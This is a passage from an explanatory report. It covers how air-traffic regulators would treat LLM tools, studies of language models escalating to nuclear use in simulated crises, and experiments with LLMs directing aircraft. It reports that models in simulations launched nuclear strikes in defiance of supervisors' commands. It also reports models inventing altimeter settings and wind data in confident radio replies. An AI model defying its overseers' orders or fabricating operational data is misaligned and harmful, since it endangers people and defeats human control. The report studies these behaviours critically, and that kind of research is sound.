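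Bedford told the subcommittee a week later that SMART was still in validation. He said airlines were using it to find better routes for the flight plans they submit, and that the FAA had expanded it because aviation companies wanted to test routes outside the capital region. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready, Bedford mentioned a safety officer embedded in the project and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmark. Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, responded that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, labour groups should be confirming it, and "we are hearing the opposite".

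House Democrats have also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety assessments for SMART. Meanwhile, the FAA is validating the tool in live use. Live validation may be defensible for a planning tool whose suggestions pass through several people, but it would be very hard to defend for software that keeps aircraft apart.

### Who approves a ground system in the United States

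The FAA regulates aviation and also runs American air-traffic control. A company that wants to put new equipment on an airliner needs approval from the FAA, an outside regulator. But when the FAA adopts software for its own control centres, one part of the agency buys and uses it while another part, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, supervises.

The main safety step is an internal assessment. Staff describe the change, list what could go wrong, estimate how severe and how likely each hazard is, decide how to reduce the risks they consider too high, and record the result in a signed document. For a major system, an In-Service Decision then authorises operational use. The oversight office must approve the measures taken against any hazard initially rated high-risk, and any change to the minimum distances between aircraft. An LLM that issued headings to pilots would almost certainly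 raise high-risk hazards. A planning tool may raise none, in which case much less of the work needs the office's approval.

In their October letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers asked whether SMART had gone through both steps and whether the FAA had waived or shortened any review to meet the launch date. More than six weeks later, the November letter reported that no substantive proof of validation had yet been received.

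The October letter also cited a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, which means agencies must test it before use, have an independent reviewer check an impact assessment, and train the operators. But it generally treats AI as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that affects rights or safety. The Transportation Department could argue that SMART doesn't meet this definition because managers make the decisions. It could also waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum is a weaker safeguard than a statute because a future administration could replace it.

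One FAA document, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), deals with LLMs by name. It allowed staff to use approved generative software, required a person to check all its output, and barred staff from citing that output as direct authority for a decision. It was an office policy, mostly about confidentiality, copyright and accuracy, and did not address keeping aircraft separated. It was an interim notice with a cancellation date of March 2026.

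The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out broader principles for future rules, and neither approves nor forbids any particular system. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to riskier ones. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because engineers can test a fixed model and then rely on it not to change. It also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility has to stay with the people who build and use it.

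### Europe's rules and the AI Act

European law distinguishes more sharply between planning traffic and separating it. Under a 2023 regulation, ground equipment that supports controller-pilot communication or the separation of aircraft needs a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Equipment for flow management generally needs only a statement that it complies with the rules. A European version of SMART would probably need only that statement, while an LLM that gave pilots headings would need a certificate, the strictest of the requirements. The organisation running the control centre must also assess the safety of introducing the system and notify the authority that oversees it, which can delay the introduction until it has completed a review.

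EASA's guidance on machine learning, updated in 2024, sorts applications by how people and software share the work. At level 1 the software assists a person, at level 2 a person and the software work as a team, and at level 3 the software acts with little or no supervision. The detailed guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so an applicant seeking approval for an LLM that separates aircraft by itself would have no detailed method to follow.

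Even at the lower levels, developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their training data cover those conditions. This is feasible for a model trained on radar tracks but much harder for an LLM trained on a large part of the internet, because its developer may be unable to say which of the training text concerns air traffic. In November 2025 EASA put a first set of detailed AI specifications out for consultation, and it planned a second proposal to apply them to particular fields of aviation.

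The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, adds little to the regulation of air-traffic control. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, which two annexes define. Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure and names road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure, but not air traffic. Annex I lists product-safety laws and includes the EU's main aviation safety regulation, but only as far as it concerns the design and production of unmanned aircraft. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not make a ground-based control system high-risk merely because it directs aircraft.

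The EU AI Act reaches air-traffic control indirectly. Article 108 amends the aviation regulation so that, when the European Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components in air-traffic management, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. EASA drafts such rules for the Commission, and its 2025 proposal follows these requirements. If the Commission adopts the rules, control centres would have to follow them under aviation law.

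### Does any rule forbid it?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards that national rules build on. It doesn't certify equipment or run control centres, and a state that departs from a standard can notify ICAO of the difference. Its standards for air-traffic services don't mention language models, but they require a safety assessment and consultation with the service's users before any significant safety-related change.

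None of these American, European or international rules expressly forbids an LLM from issuing separation instructions. Controller licensing comes closest to a ban. ICAO, the EU and the FAA all require controllers to hold qualifications that only a human can obtain, with age, training and in most cases medical requirements. A lawyer could argue that this reserves the job for people, or that the rules only set conditions for the people who do it and don't cover software that might replace them. The rules were written on the assumption that controllers would be human, so they don't settle the point.

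The practical obstacle is approval. An applicant would have to list the ways the model could give a wrong instruction, show that each was rare enough, and explain why the evidence would still hold for a request nobody had tested. The missing specification therefore becomes a legal burden on the applicant, which may keep LLMs from separating aircraft for a long time. But the regulator judges the evidence, so it could approve such a system without a vote in any legislature. In the United States, the regulator would be assessing its own system.

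## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises are quick to threaten nuclear war, and in some games they usually use nuclear weapons. How often they do so depends heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt. The same model can also give different advice when asked the same question twice, which may matter more for the uses militaries are considering.

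### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, has the best-known result: nuclear use in 95% of its simulated crises. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The two imaginary countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so one has more warheads and the other has a much larger army. Each of the seven scenarios gave a reason for the crisis, such as a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals or fear of a first strike.

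Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions that Payne adapted from the work of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist. Payne gave each action a number, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Complete surrender is −95, a return to pre-crisis positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres is 1,000. Nuclear signalling starts at 125. The lowest action in which a nuclear weapon hits an enemy target is a tactical strike on a military target, at 450. Payne counted that action and everything above it as nuclear use.

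The models differed in how far they escalated. The figures below show the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to strike cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

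All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about a feared first strike. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by giving any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of moving up one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and accidents raised both to 1,000, the level for all-out nuclear war. A few of the paper's footnotes describe these two outcomes as GPT-5.2's own choices.

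Deadlines made a large difference. Nine games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In one contest over minerals, it was behind on the final turn, and its reasoning described the alternative to nuclear use as "certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited strike and won. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers. He thinks this training raises the threshold for escalation without ruling it out, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario.

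Even when they were losing badly, the models never chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which lie below zero and range from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory action anyone chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Nuclear use rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counted 28 occasions on which a model chose a rung at 450 or above and the opponent had another turn. The opponent de-escalated on four of them.

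### What the 95% figure measures

Payne's percentage must mean 20 games out of 21, since 19 would be 90% and 21 would be 100%. So few games leave a lot of room for chance. A standard way to express this is an exact 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. (The 95% here is a conventional level of confidence and has nothing to do with Payne's figure.) If *p* is the underlying rate of nuclear use per game, the two ends of the range solve these equations:

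lower end: 21*p*²⁰(1 − *p*) + *p*²¹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.762

upper end: 1 − *p*²¹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.999

The left side of the first equation is the chance of seeing nuclear use in 20 or more of 21 games, which would be 2.5% if the true rate were 76.2%. The left side of the second is the chance of seeing it in 20 or fewer. The result is therefore consistent with any true rate from about 76% to 99.9%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the games as independent even though the same three models and seven scenarios recurred.

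More games would narrow the range, but the results would still apply only to these models in these scenarios. Payne did not draw his scenarios from a representative sample of real crises, so the figure is not an estimate of the probability that an AI would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

The definition of nuclear use is also slightly too broad. Two of the rungs above 450 are threats against cities, not strikes, and Payne notes three times a state made such a threat before either side had used a weapon. An accident could also push a threat at 350 past the threshold. The 95% may therefore include one or two games in which no model chose a nuclear strike.

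The study's 95% figure counts games, not decisions, but public accounts have often changed what it refers to. While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic for unrestricted use of its models, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, wrote in *Code Red for Humanity?* (2026) that models "went for the nuclear option" in 95% of cases. The strategist Peter W. Singer wrote in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. The models made about 650 choices in all, and Payne counted 28 of 450 or above. Even if both sides had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, adding 42 more, the total would be about one choice in nine.

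### The 2024 experiments

Earlier studies used much weaker models and found that nuclear use was rarer. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used one language model to control all eight imaginary countries in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (neutral, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack) and ran ten simulations of each combination.

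GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions. Because the eight simulated countries together take several hundred actions in two weeks, even these low rates can lead to nuclear use within a single simulation. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation in the neutral scenario, which begins with no prior attacks. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers' escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, and they found no pattern that could have predicted these jumps.

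The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. It is GPT-4 before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Companies rarely offer such versions as products, but Rivera and colleagues point to evidence that users can fairly easily remove much of a finished model's safety training. They called their study a proof of concept.

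Payne and Rivera used no human players. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national-security experts and divided them into 48 teams, each advising the US president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same crisis. The game had no nuclear option. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

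This count treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most closely, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. The models were not consistently more aggressive than the experts, since all three more strongly favoured holding fire unless fired upon.

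The simulated teams hardly argued, and the models made little use of the players' descriptions. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, but found no significant difference in what the teams did. The CIA's tool for simulating foreign leaders depends on a model's ability to behave as the person described would. These models lacked that ability, although newer ones may well be better at it.

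### The same question asked twice

Crisis advisers normally write recommendations instead of picking them from a list, so Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth let five models answer in their own words in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024). They gave each model the same Taiwan Strait briefing 20 times, asked what the president should do, and repeated the whole exercise 20 times.

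The researchers compared every pair of answers with software that scores differences in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scale, they altered ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning but keeping the form produced 0.37. They chose 0.25 as a cautious threshold for a real difference. By that standard, all five models gave advice that differed in substance from one attempt to the next, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

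Shrivastava and colleagues also turned off the models' random choice between likely words, then reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than random word choice had.

Newer models are still inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on language-model systems for the US military. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advises a nuclear-armed state, which can do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force.

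The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini used nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58%.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the scenarios differed only in the state being advised. Three models became more likely to choose nuclear options when the researchers told them that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. Some of this variation could be sensible, because a weak state may need a different strategy from a strong one, and the scenarios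 have no correct answers to check against. But the user learns nothing about the crisis from differences between a model's answers to an identical prompt.

Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English.

The gap between nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers and nuclear use in 95% of games is smaller than it looks, because each game includes many choices. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If each choice independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in 32 choices would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. Payne's scenarios and scoring probably explain much of the remaining gap.

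### Did the games invite escalation?

There is a good case that Payne's simulation encouraged models to escalate. Its rules shift territory towards whichever side acted higher on the escalation ladder, and a side that gains enough territory wins. A threat against cities earns its full value only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. Some of the prompts also encourage escalation. Models read in the first-strike scenario that failing to act preemptively means "certain destruction", and in the alliance scenario that others will see inaction as weakness. A player that took these instructions at face value would have strong reasons to escalate.

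Payne responds to a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave in a certain way. He points out that all three models had the same setting but behaved very differently, and that each behaved consistently whichever country it led. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, so the rules don't force players to use nuclear weapons. His response is weaker against the complaint about scoring, because a set of rules can raise every model's rate of escalation without removing the differences between them.

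The lack of human players is a more serious problem for some claims about the study. Singer describes as accurate a *New York Post* headline that called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The study can't show that, because no humans played Payne's game. Payne compares the models with history, in which no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. He concedes that this record may be misleading, because we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues doesn't support the headline either, since their game had no nuclear option and their models are now old.

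Another objection is that nothing was at stake. People in a war game know that nobody will die, so they might act differently in a real crisis. A language model advising a real president would still receive its information as text or other data, so for models the objection depends on how closely the test material resembles the real material. Payne's prompts, with their "Premier Beta" and tidy estimates of fighting power, don't resemble it very closely. But he also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a real crisis wouldn't give it to them.

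A model might also detect that it is in a game. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but country names like Red and Purple are a strong clue. A model that detected the game might choose more reckless actions than it would recommend in a real crisis, or more cautious ones if the game resembled a safety test. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone which happened, so the rates in a real crisis could be higher or lower.

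Singer's main criticism is that the scenario of an AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic ways in which AI could lead people to start a nuclear war. He lists arms races, misjudgements based on false or faked information, and fast new weapons that leave leaders less time to think. He argues that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life, and that voters would punish one who tried. He also writes that militaries want AI for conventional wars with thousands of moving targets, whereas they choose most nuclear targets well in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

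Singer is probably right about delegation, which nobody is seriously proposing. He also says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But AI can help form that judgement, as the false report about the Chinese ship did for the commanders who prepared to intercept it. Singer himself warns about this kind of misjudgement, so experiments on how models advise in a crisis are more relevant to his concerns than he allows.

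### A poor decider and an unsteady adviser

The evidence against letting these models decide whether to use nuclear weapons is strong, even if Payne's games exaggerate how often they would use them. A machine with launch authority would have to be right almost every time, including in situations nobody had tested. GPT-5.2 looked cautious in open-ended games, so a government that had tested it only in those would have had little warning of what it did under a deadline. Orders may not restrain a model either. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that models in simulations launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands, and that enhanced reasoning did not reduce the risk. The same paper argues that there is not yet any way to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead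 to catastrophic escalation.

When a model serves as an adviser, inconsistency is the more practical problem. An officer who asks a question once sees one fluent answer and doesn't learn that four more attempts might have produced something different. Staff could ask several times, reword the question, consult more than one model and report how far the answers differ. Jensen and colleagues recommend similar checks for researchers who test models. But these checks take time, and a missile warning leaves very little. The warning would also impose a deadline, and GPT-5.2 became far more willing to escalate when it faced one.

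An adviser can also do harm by leaving options out. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne's models had concessions on their list of options in every game and never chose one. If a model with the same tendency drafted the president's options, they might not include a concession unless someone on the staff added one.

Language models look more useful for research and training long before a crisis, when analysts have time to discard a bizarre result. Payne suggests running thousands of simulated crises to see how deterrence might fail, provided researchers first establish where the models do and don't behave like people. Lamparth and colleagues see a similar use in testing more ways to avoid accidental escalation than human war games can cover.

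## Can language models direct aircraft safely enough?

No published experiment has shown that a language model can keep aircraft apart as reliably as air-traffic control requires. One LLM agent resolved 99% of its simulated conflicts, which are predicted breaches of the minimum separation, but a European safety target limits air-traffic management to contributing to about one accident per 65 million flight hours. The experiments also tend to test either the geometry of separating aircraft or the conversation with pilots, while a controller has to handle both at once.

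### Conflicts in a simulator

*Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, 2024) describes an early experiment in which language models were connected to BlueSky, an open-source air-traffic simulator, and given 120 conflicts to resolve. Each involved two to four aircraft that would collide if nobody intervened.

The model could call several tools. One listed every aircraft's position, speed and altitude, and another reported which pairs were in conflict and how soon they would come closest. A third monitored the traffic for a chosen time, and a fourth sent commands such as a new heading. In some runs the model could also search an "experience library" of notes that a model had written on earlier conflicts. Other runs split the work among three agents, one to plan the solution, one to carry it out and one to verify it.

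| Set-up | Resolved | Separation lost | Collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o with library | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o as three agents | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B alone | 62 | 45 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B with library | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B as three agents | 115 | 3 | 2 |

Some of the failures were basic. One agent told an aircraft to descend to 22,800 feet when another was flying level at 22,500, although its prompt included the required vertical separation. A planning agent sent two aircraft to 36,200 feet to avoid other traffic, which created a new conflict between them. The agents also had trouble judging whether to act at once or keep watching.

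GPT-4o is now an old model, but the later BlueSky studies used even smaller ones, so they are weak evidence of what the best systems of 2026 could do. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, Xue, Verma and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, to steer one aircraft past five others. The simulation was two-dimensional, separate software detected the conflicts, and the model only chose among five turns. Its success rate over 1,000 runs rose from 65.9% before training to 94.8% after.

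An untrained neural network that turned more or less at random succeeded 64.3% of the time, so the starting score reflects an easy test more than any skill. After training, the same small network reached 96.1% and made fewer unnecessary turns. The paper's abstract reports the 96.1% as the language-model agent's score, but its detailed results list it as the small network's. The network had about 12,000 adjustable parameters, compared with more than seven million in the part of GPT-2 that the researchers trained.

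Drones were harder to direct safely. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated 25 to 30 delivery drones over a Texas city and let a seven-billion-parameter model control ten of them. It could only make each drone speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Before extra training, 5 to 20% of the model's drones finished without a near mid-air collision, depending on the scenario. The best training method raised this to between 52 and 77%, with ten runs per scenario.

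The training examples came from a set of if-then rules, so the model learned to imitate an existing program. Sharifi and colleagues leave a proper comparison with such programs to future work. They found that the model's behaviour worsened when the prompt's format changed. Each decision took about 0.2 seconds per drone, even though they capped answers at a few words. Longer reasoning might improve the decisions, but it would take more time.

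### Sounding like a controller

BlueSky takes typed commands, so these experiments leave out the radio. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested radio communication in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*. They transcribed the radio exchanges from a small plane's flight around San Francisco Bay, then had nine models answer the pilot's 36 calls in order. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no tools and no view of the traffic.

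GPT-5.5 graded a selection of the replies out of five. They averaged about 4.1 for using callsigns properly but only 2.1 for operational correctness, and even GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 2.86 on correctness. A human expert who regraded 180 replies gave scores about a point higher but also rated correctness lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, so the two sets of grades weren't independent.

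The test was partly unfair because a human controller without a radar picture would also give some wrong instructions. But a human would probably say that the radar was down. The models produced confident replies in correct radio style, which gave a pilot no reason to question them.

The models also tended to invent winds and altimeter settings when Ghazanfari and colleagues showed them the real controller's messages from earlier in the flight, which included such data. An altimeter setting that is wrong by one inch of mercury puts an aircraft about 1,000 feet above or below where its pilot thinks it is, which is the usual vertical separation between aircraft.

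GPT-4o was given the aircraft's positions but no conversation with pilots, and these models were given only the conversation. A current model with live traffic data and a pilot who can reply might do much better than either, or might make both kinds of error.

### Listening instead of instructing

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that language models should stay outside the control loop for now, but could draft routine transmissions, support training simulators or screen recorded conversations.

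Another possible use is read-back checking. After a controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. Software could also check the read-back and alert the controller if the pilot repeated "descend to 8,000 feet" as "6,000". *SCOPE* (2026) proposes an LLM framework for this task.

The software first has to turn speech into text. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) deals with the problem of accents, and also notes that controllers talk fast and their transmissions can echo. Developers have improved results considerably by retraining general speech recognisers on aviation speech. However, the usual measure, the word error rate, counts a misheard greeting the same as a misheard altitude. *AIRHILT* (2025) points out that this measure doesn't show how mistakes affect pilots and controllers in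 a critical event.

False alarms could also make an accurate checker annoying to use. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of read-backs contain an error, and that the software catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 read-backs, it would raise 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

At small airports without a control tower, pilots announce their positions to one another. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) uses language models to read transcripts of these calls alongside weather reports, charts and aircraft tracks, and to classify situations as normal or dangerous. Ghazanfari and colleagues report a score above 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms.

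A score like that would rule a system out as a controller, but it may be good enough for checking pilots' read-backs alongside the controller. If the software misses an error, the controller can still catch it, as happens today. The benefit shrinks if controllers come to rely on the software and listen less carefully.

### Project Bluebird

The most realistic tests of AI controllers probably come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the main provider of British air-traffic services), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers have built a digital twin, or software model, of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the twin as a place to develop AI controllers safely and have qualified humans assess them.

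The project's controllers are mostly not language models. Hawk follows rules that researchers drew from interviews with experts. Falcon uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate routes and keeps the better ones. Bluebird researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, as in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026). They do use LLMs to write practice scenarios for controllers' training, where a mistake wastes time but endangers nobody. Gould, De Ath and colleagues did this in *AirTrafficGen*.

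Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested Hawk and Falcon on a version of the first course that NATS gives its trainees. Instructors watched each agent handle three half-hour exercises from a hidden test set. A certified assessor then graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not talking to pilots. In January 2025 Falcon was satisfactory only at coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory at any of the four skills. By August a revised Hawk was satisfactory at every skill except safety.

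Hawk failed on safety even though it kept the aircraft separated throughout. The assessor's comments record one unsafe clearance and six failures to "ensure" separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, if one aircraft needs to climb through another's altitude, a controller could clear it all the way up and plan to turn it later, or stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed. Both plans may work, but only the second is safe if the radio fails. Either plan would have counted as a success in the BlueSky experiments.

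According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project also aims to run the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. In a shadow trial, software follows real traffic without controlling it.

### How rare a failure has to be

In its safety requirement ESARR 4 (2001), EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation, set a target that air-traffic management should directly contribute to no more than 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one every 65 million hours. EU law has since largely replaced EUROCONTROL's requirements, but the figure still shows how safe air-traffic management is expected to be.

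Testing can demonstrate such low rates only with an enormous number of trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

GPT-4o with its library had no collisions or near misses in 120 conflicts. By this formula, its true failure rate in conflicts of that kind could be as high as 3/120, or 2.5%. To show a rate below one in ten million, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure (3 ÷ 0.0000001). If one trial failed, they would need about 47 million. Showing directly that the system meets the EUROCONTROL figure would take nearly 200 million accident-free flight hours.

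If each simulation took one minute, a thousand computers could run 30 million in about three weeks. But the result would hold only for the kinds of traffic, weather and pilot behaviour that the simulator reproduces in realistic proportions. Carvell and colleagues compared Bluebird's digital twin with the simulator at the NATS training college. In one of the three exercises, about 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the error limit of 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet. The researchers checked those cases by hand, which is reasonable for grading a trainee but impossible for millions of runs. Testers would also have to start again, or justify not doing so, whenever the developer changed the model.

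The EUROCONTROL target applies to accidents, and most dangerous instructions don't cause one. Pilots question some of them, collision avoidance devices catch others, and often the aircraft miss each other anyway. If only one dangerous instruction in 10,000 led to an accident (an invented figure), the target would allow one such instruction about every 6,500 flight hours. Roughly 19,000 hours without a dangerous instruction would then be enough to show compliance. That test is much more achievable, but it allots the entire target to one cause of accidents. Someone would also have to show that the other defences still worked that well with no human controller watching.

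Human controllers also get their licences without being tested 30 million times. They need only a few years of training and supervised work, because a long operational record shows how people with that training perform. An LLM has no such record. Human controllers also make different mistakes at different times, whereas copies of one model in every control centre could all make the same mistake in the same unusual situation.

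### Why software assurance fits badly

Aviation requires more evidence than tests to show that software is safe. Under DO-278A (2011), a standard for ground-based systems from the American standards body RTCA, developers of the most critical software write down what the software must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, and link these to the code and to tests. One requirement might be to warn the controller whenever two aircraft will come within five miles of each other in the next two minutes. An auditor can trace that requirement to the lines of code that calculate the distance, or start from any line and check which requirement it serves.

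An auditor cannot trace the five-mile rule to any identifiable group of an LLM's parameters. Developers of critical software also measure how much of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch might hide a fault. This measure means very little for a typical LLM, since almost any prompt uses most of the parameters.

The side effects of correcting a language model are also hard to trace, whereas a developer of ordinary software can usually find out what else a new rule affects before adding it. Ghazanfari and colleagues had a pilot identify the models' errors, then wrote prompts with explicit rules against them. Replies to the most heavily scripted prompt scored 35% lower on similarity to the real controller's than replies to the simplest prompt. Models following the scripted prompt often answered just "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" in the conversation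 made another more likely.

### A checker between the model and the pilot

Supporters of LLM controllers could reply that the model doesn't have to be trustworthy if a separate program checks every instruction. The model proposes a new altitude, the checker calculates whether it keeps all aircraft apart, and only safe instructions reach the pilot. Such a checker can be small and deterministic, so the usual assurance methods suit it. Developers may be able to verify it formally, by proving mathematically that it meets its specification in every case the specification covers. NASA researchers have done this for the core algorithms of DAIDALUS, software that helps drones detect and avoid other aircraft.

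A more ambitious checker could work like the one in Bluebird's Mallard. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard is designed to simulate up to an hour of traffic before it commits to a manoeuvre, including changes in the wind, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. Mallard chooses its manoeuvres by rules, but the same check could be applied to an LLM's proposal. It would have prevented GPT-4o or Llama from sending the two aircraft to 36,200 feet, provided the simulation ran far enough ahead. Simulating a sample of possible futures is weaker evidence of safety than a proof, but it can cover complications that are hard to express in a proof.

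The strongest argument for letting an LLM direct aircraft is that a separate program could check its instructions, so that most of the proof of safety would rest on software that engineers know how to assure. But a checker can only compare an instruction with its own data and specification. If a pilot reports ice on the wings and cannot climb, and the model transcribes the report wrongly, the checker may still approve an instruction to climb because its map shows no danger. A false radar position would cause errors in both the checker and the model. If the model invented an altimeter setting, the checker would miss it unless the designers had made it compare the setting with the weather data.

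A program that screens the model's instructions also can't help when the model fails to give one. If the model says "Roger" while two aircraft converge, a second program must detect the conflict and trigger a response. Pilots are also left without an instruction if the screening program keeps rejecting the model's proposals. In both cases, a human controller or conventional software must quickly produce a safe instruction. A human could do this only after following the traffic closely. If conventional software can reliably find safe instructions in the hardest cases, it could do so in the easy ones too, which would leave the LLM with little to do except talk to pilots.

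## Does human approval make these uses safe?

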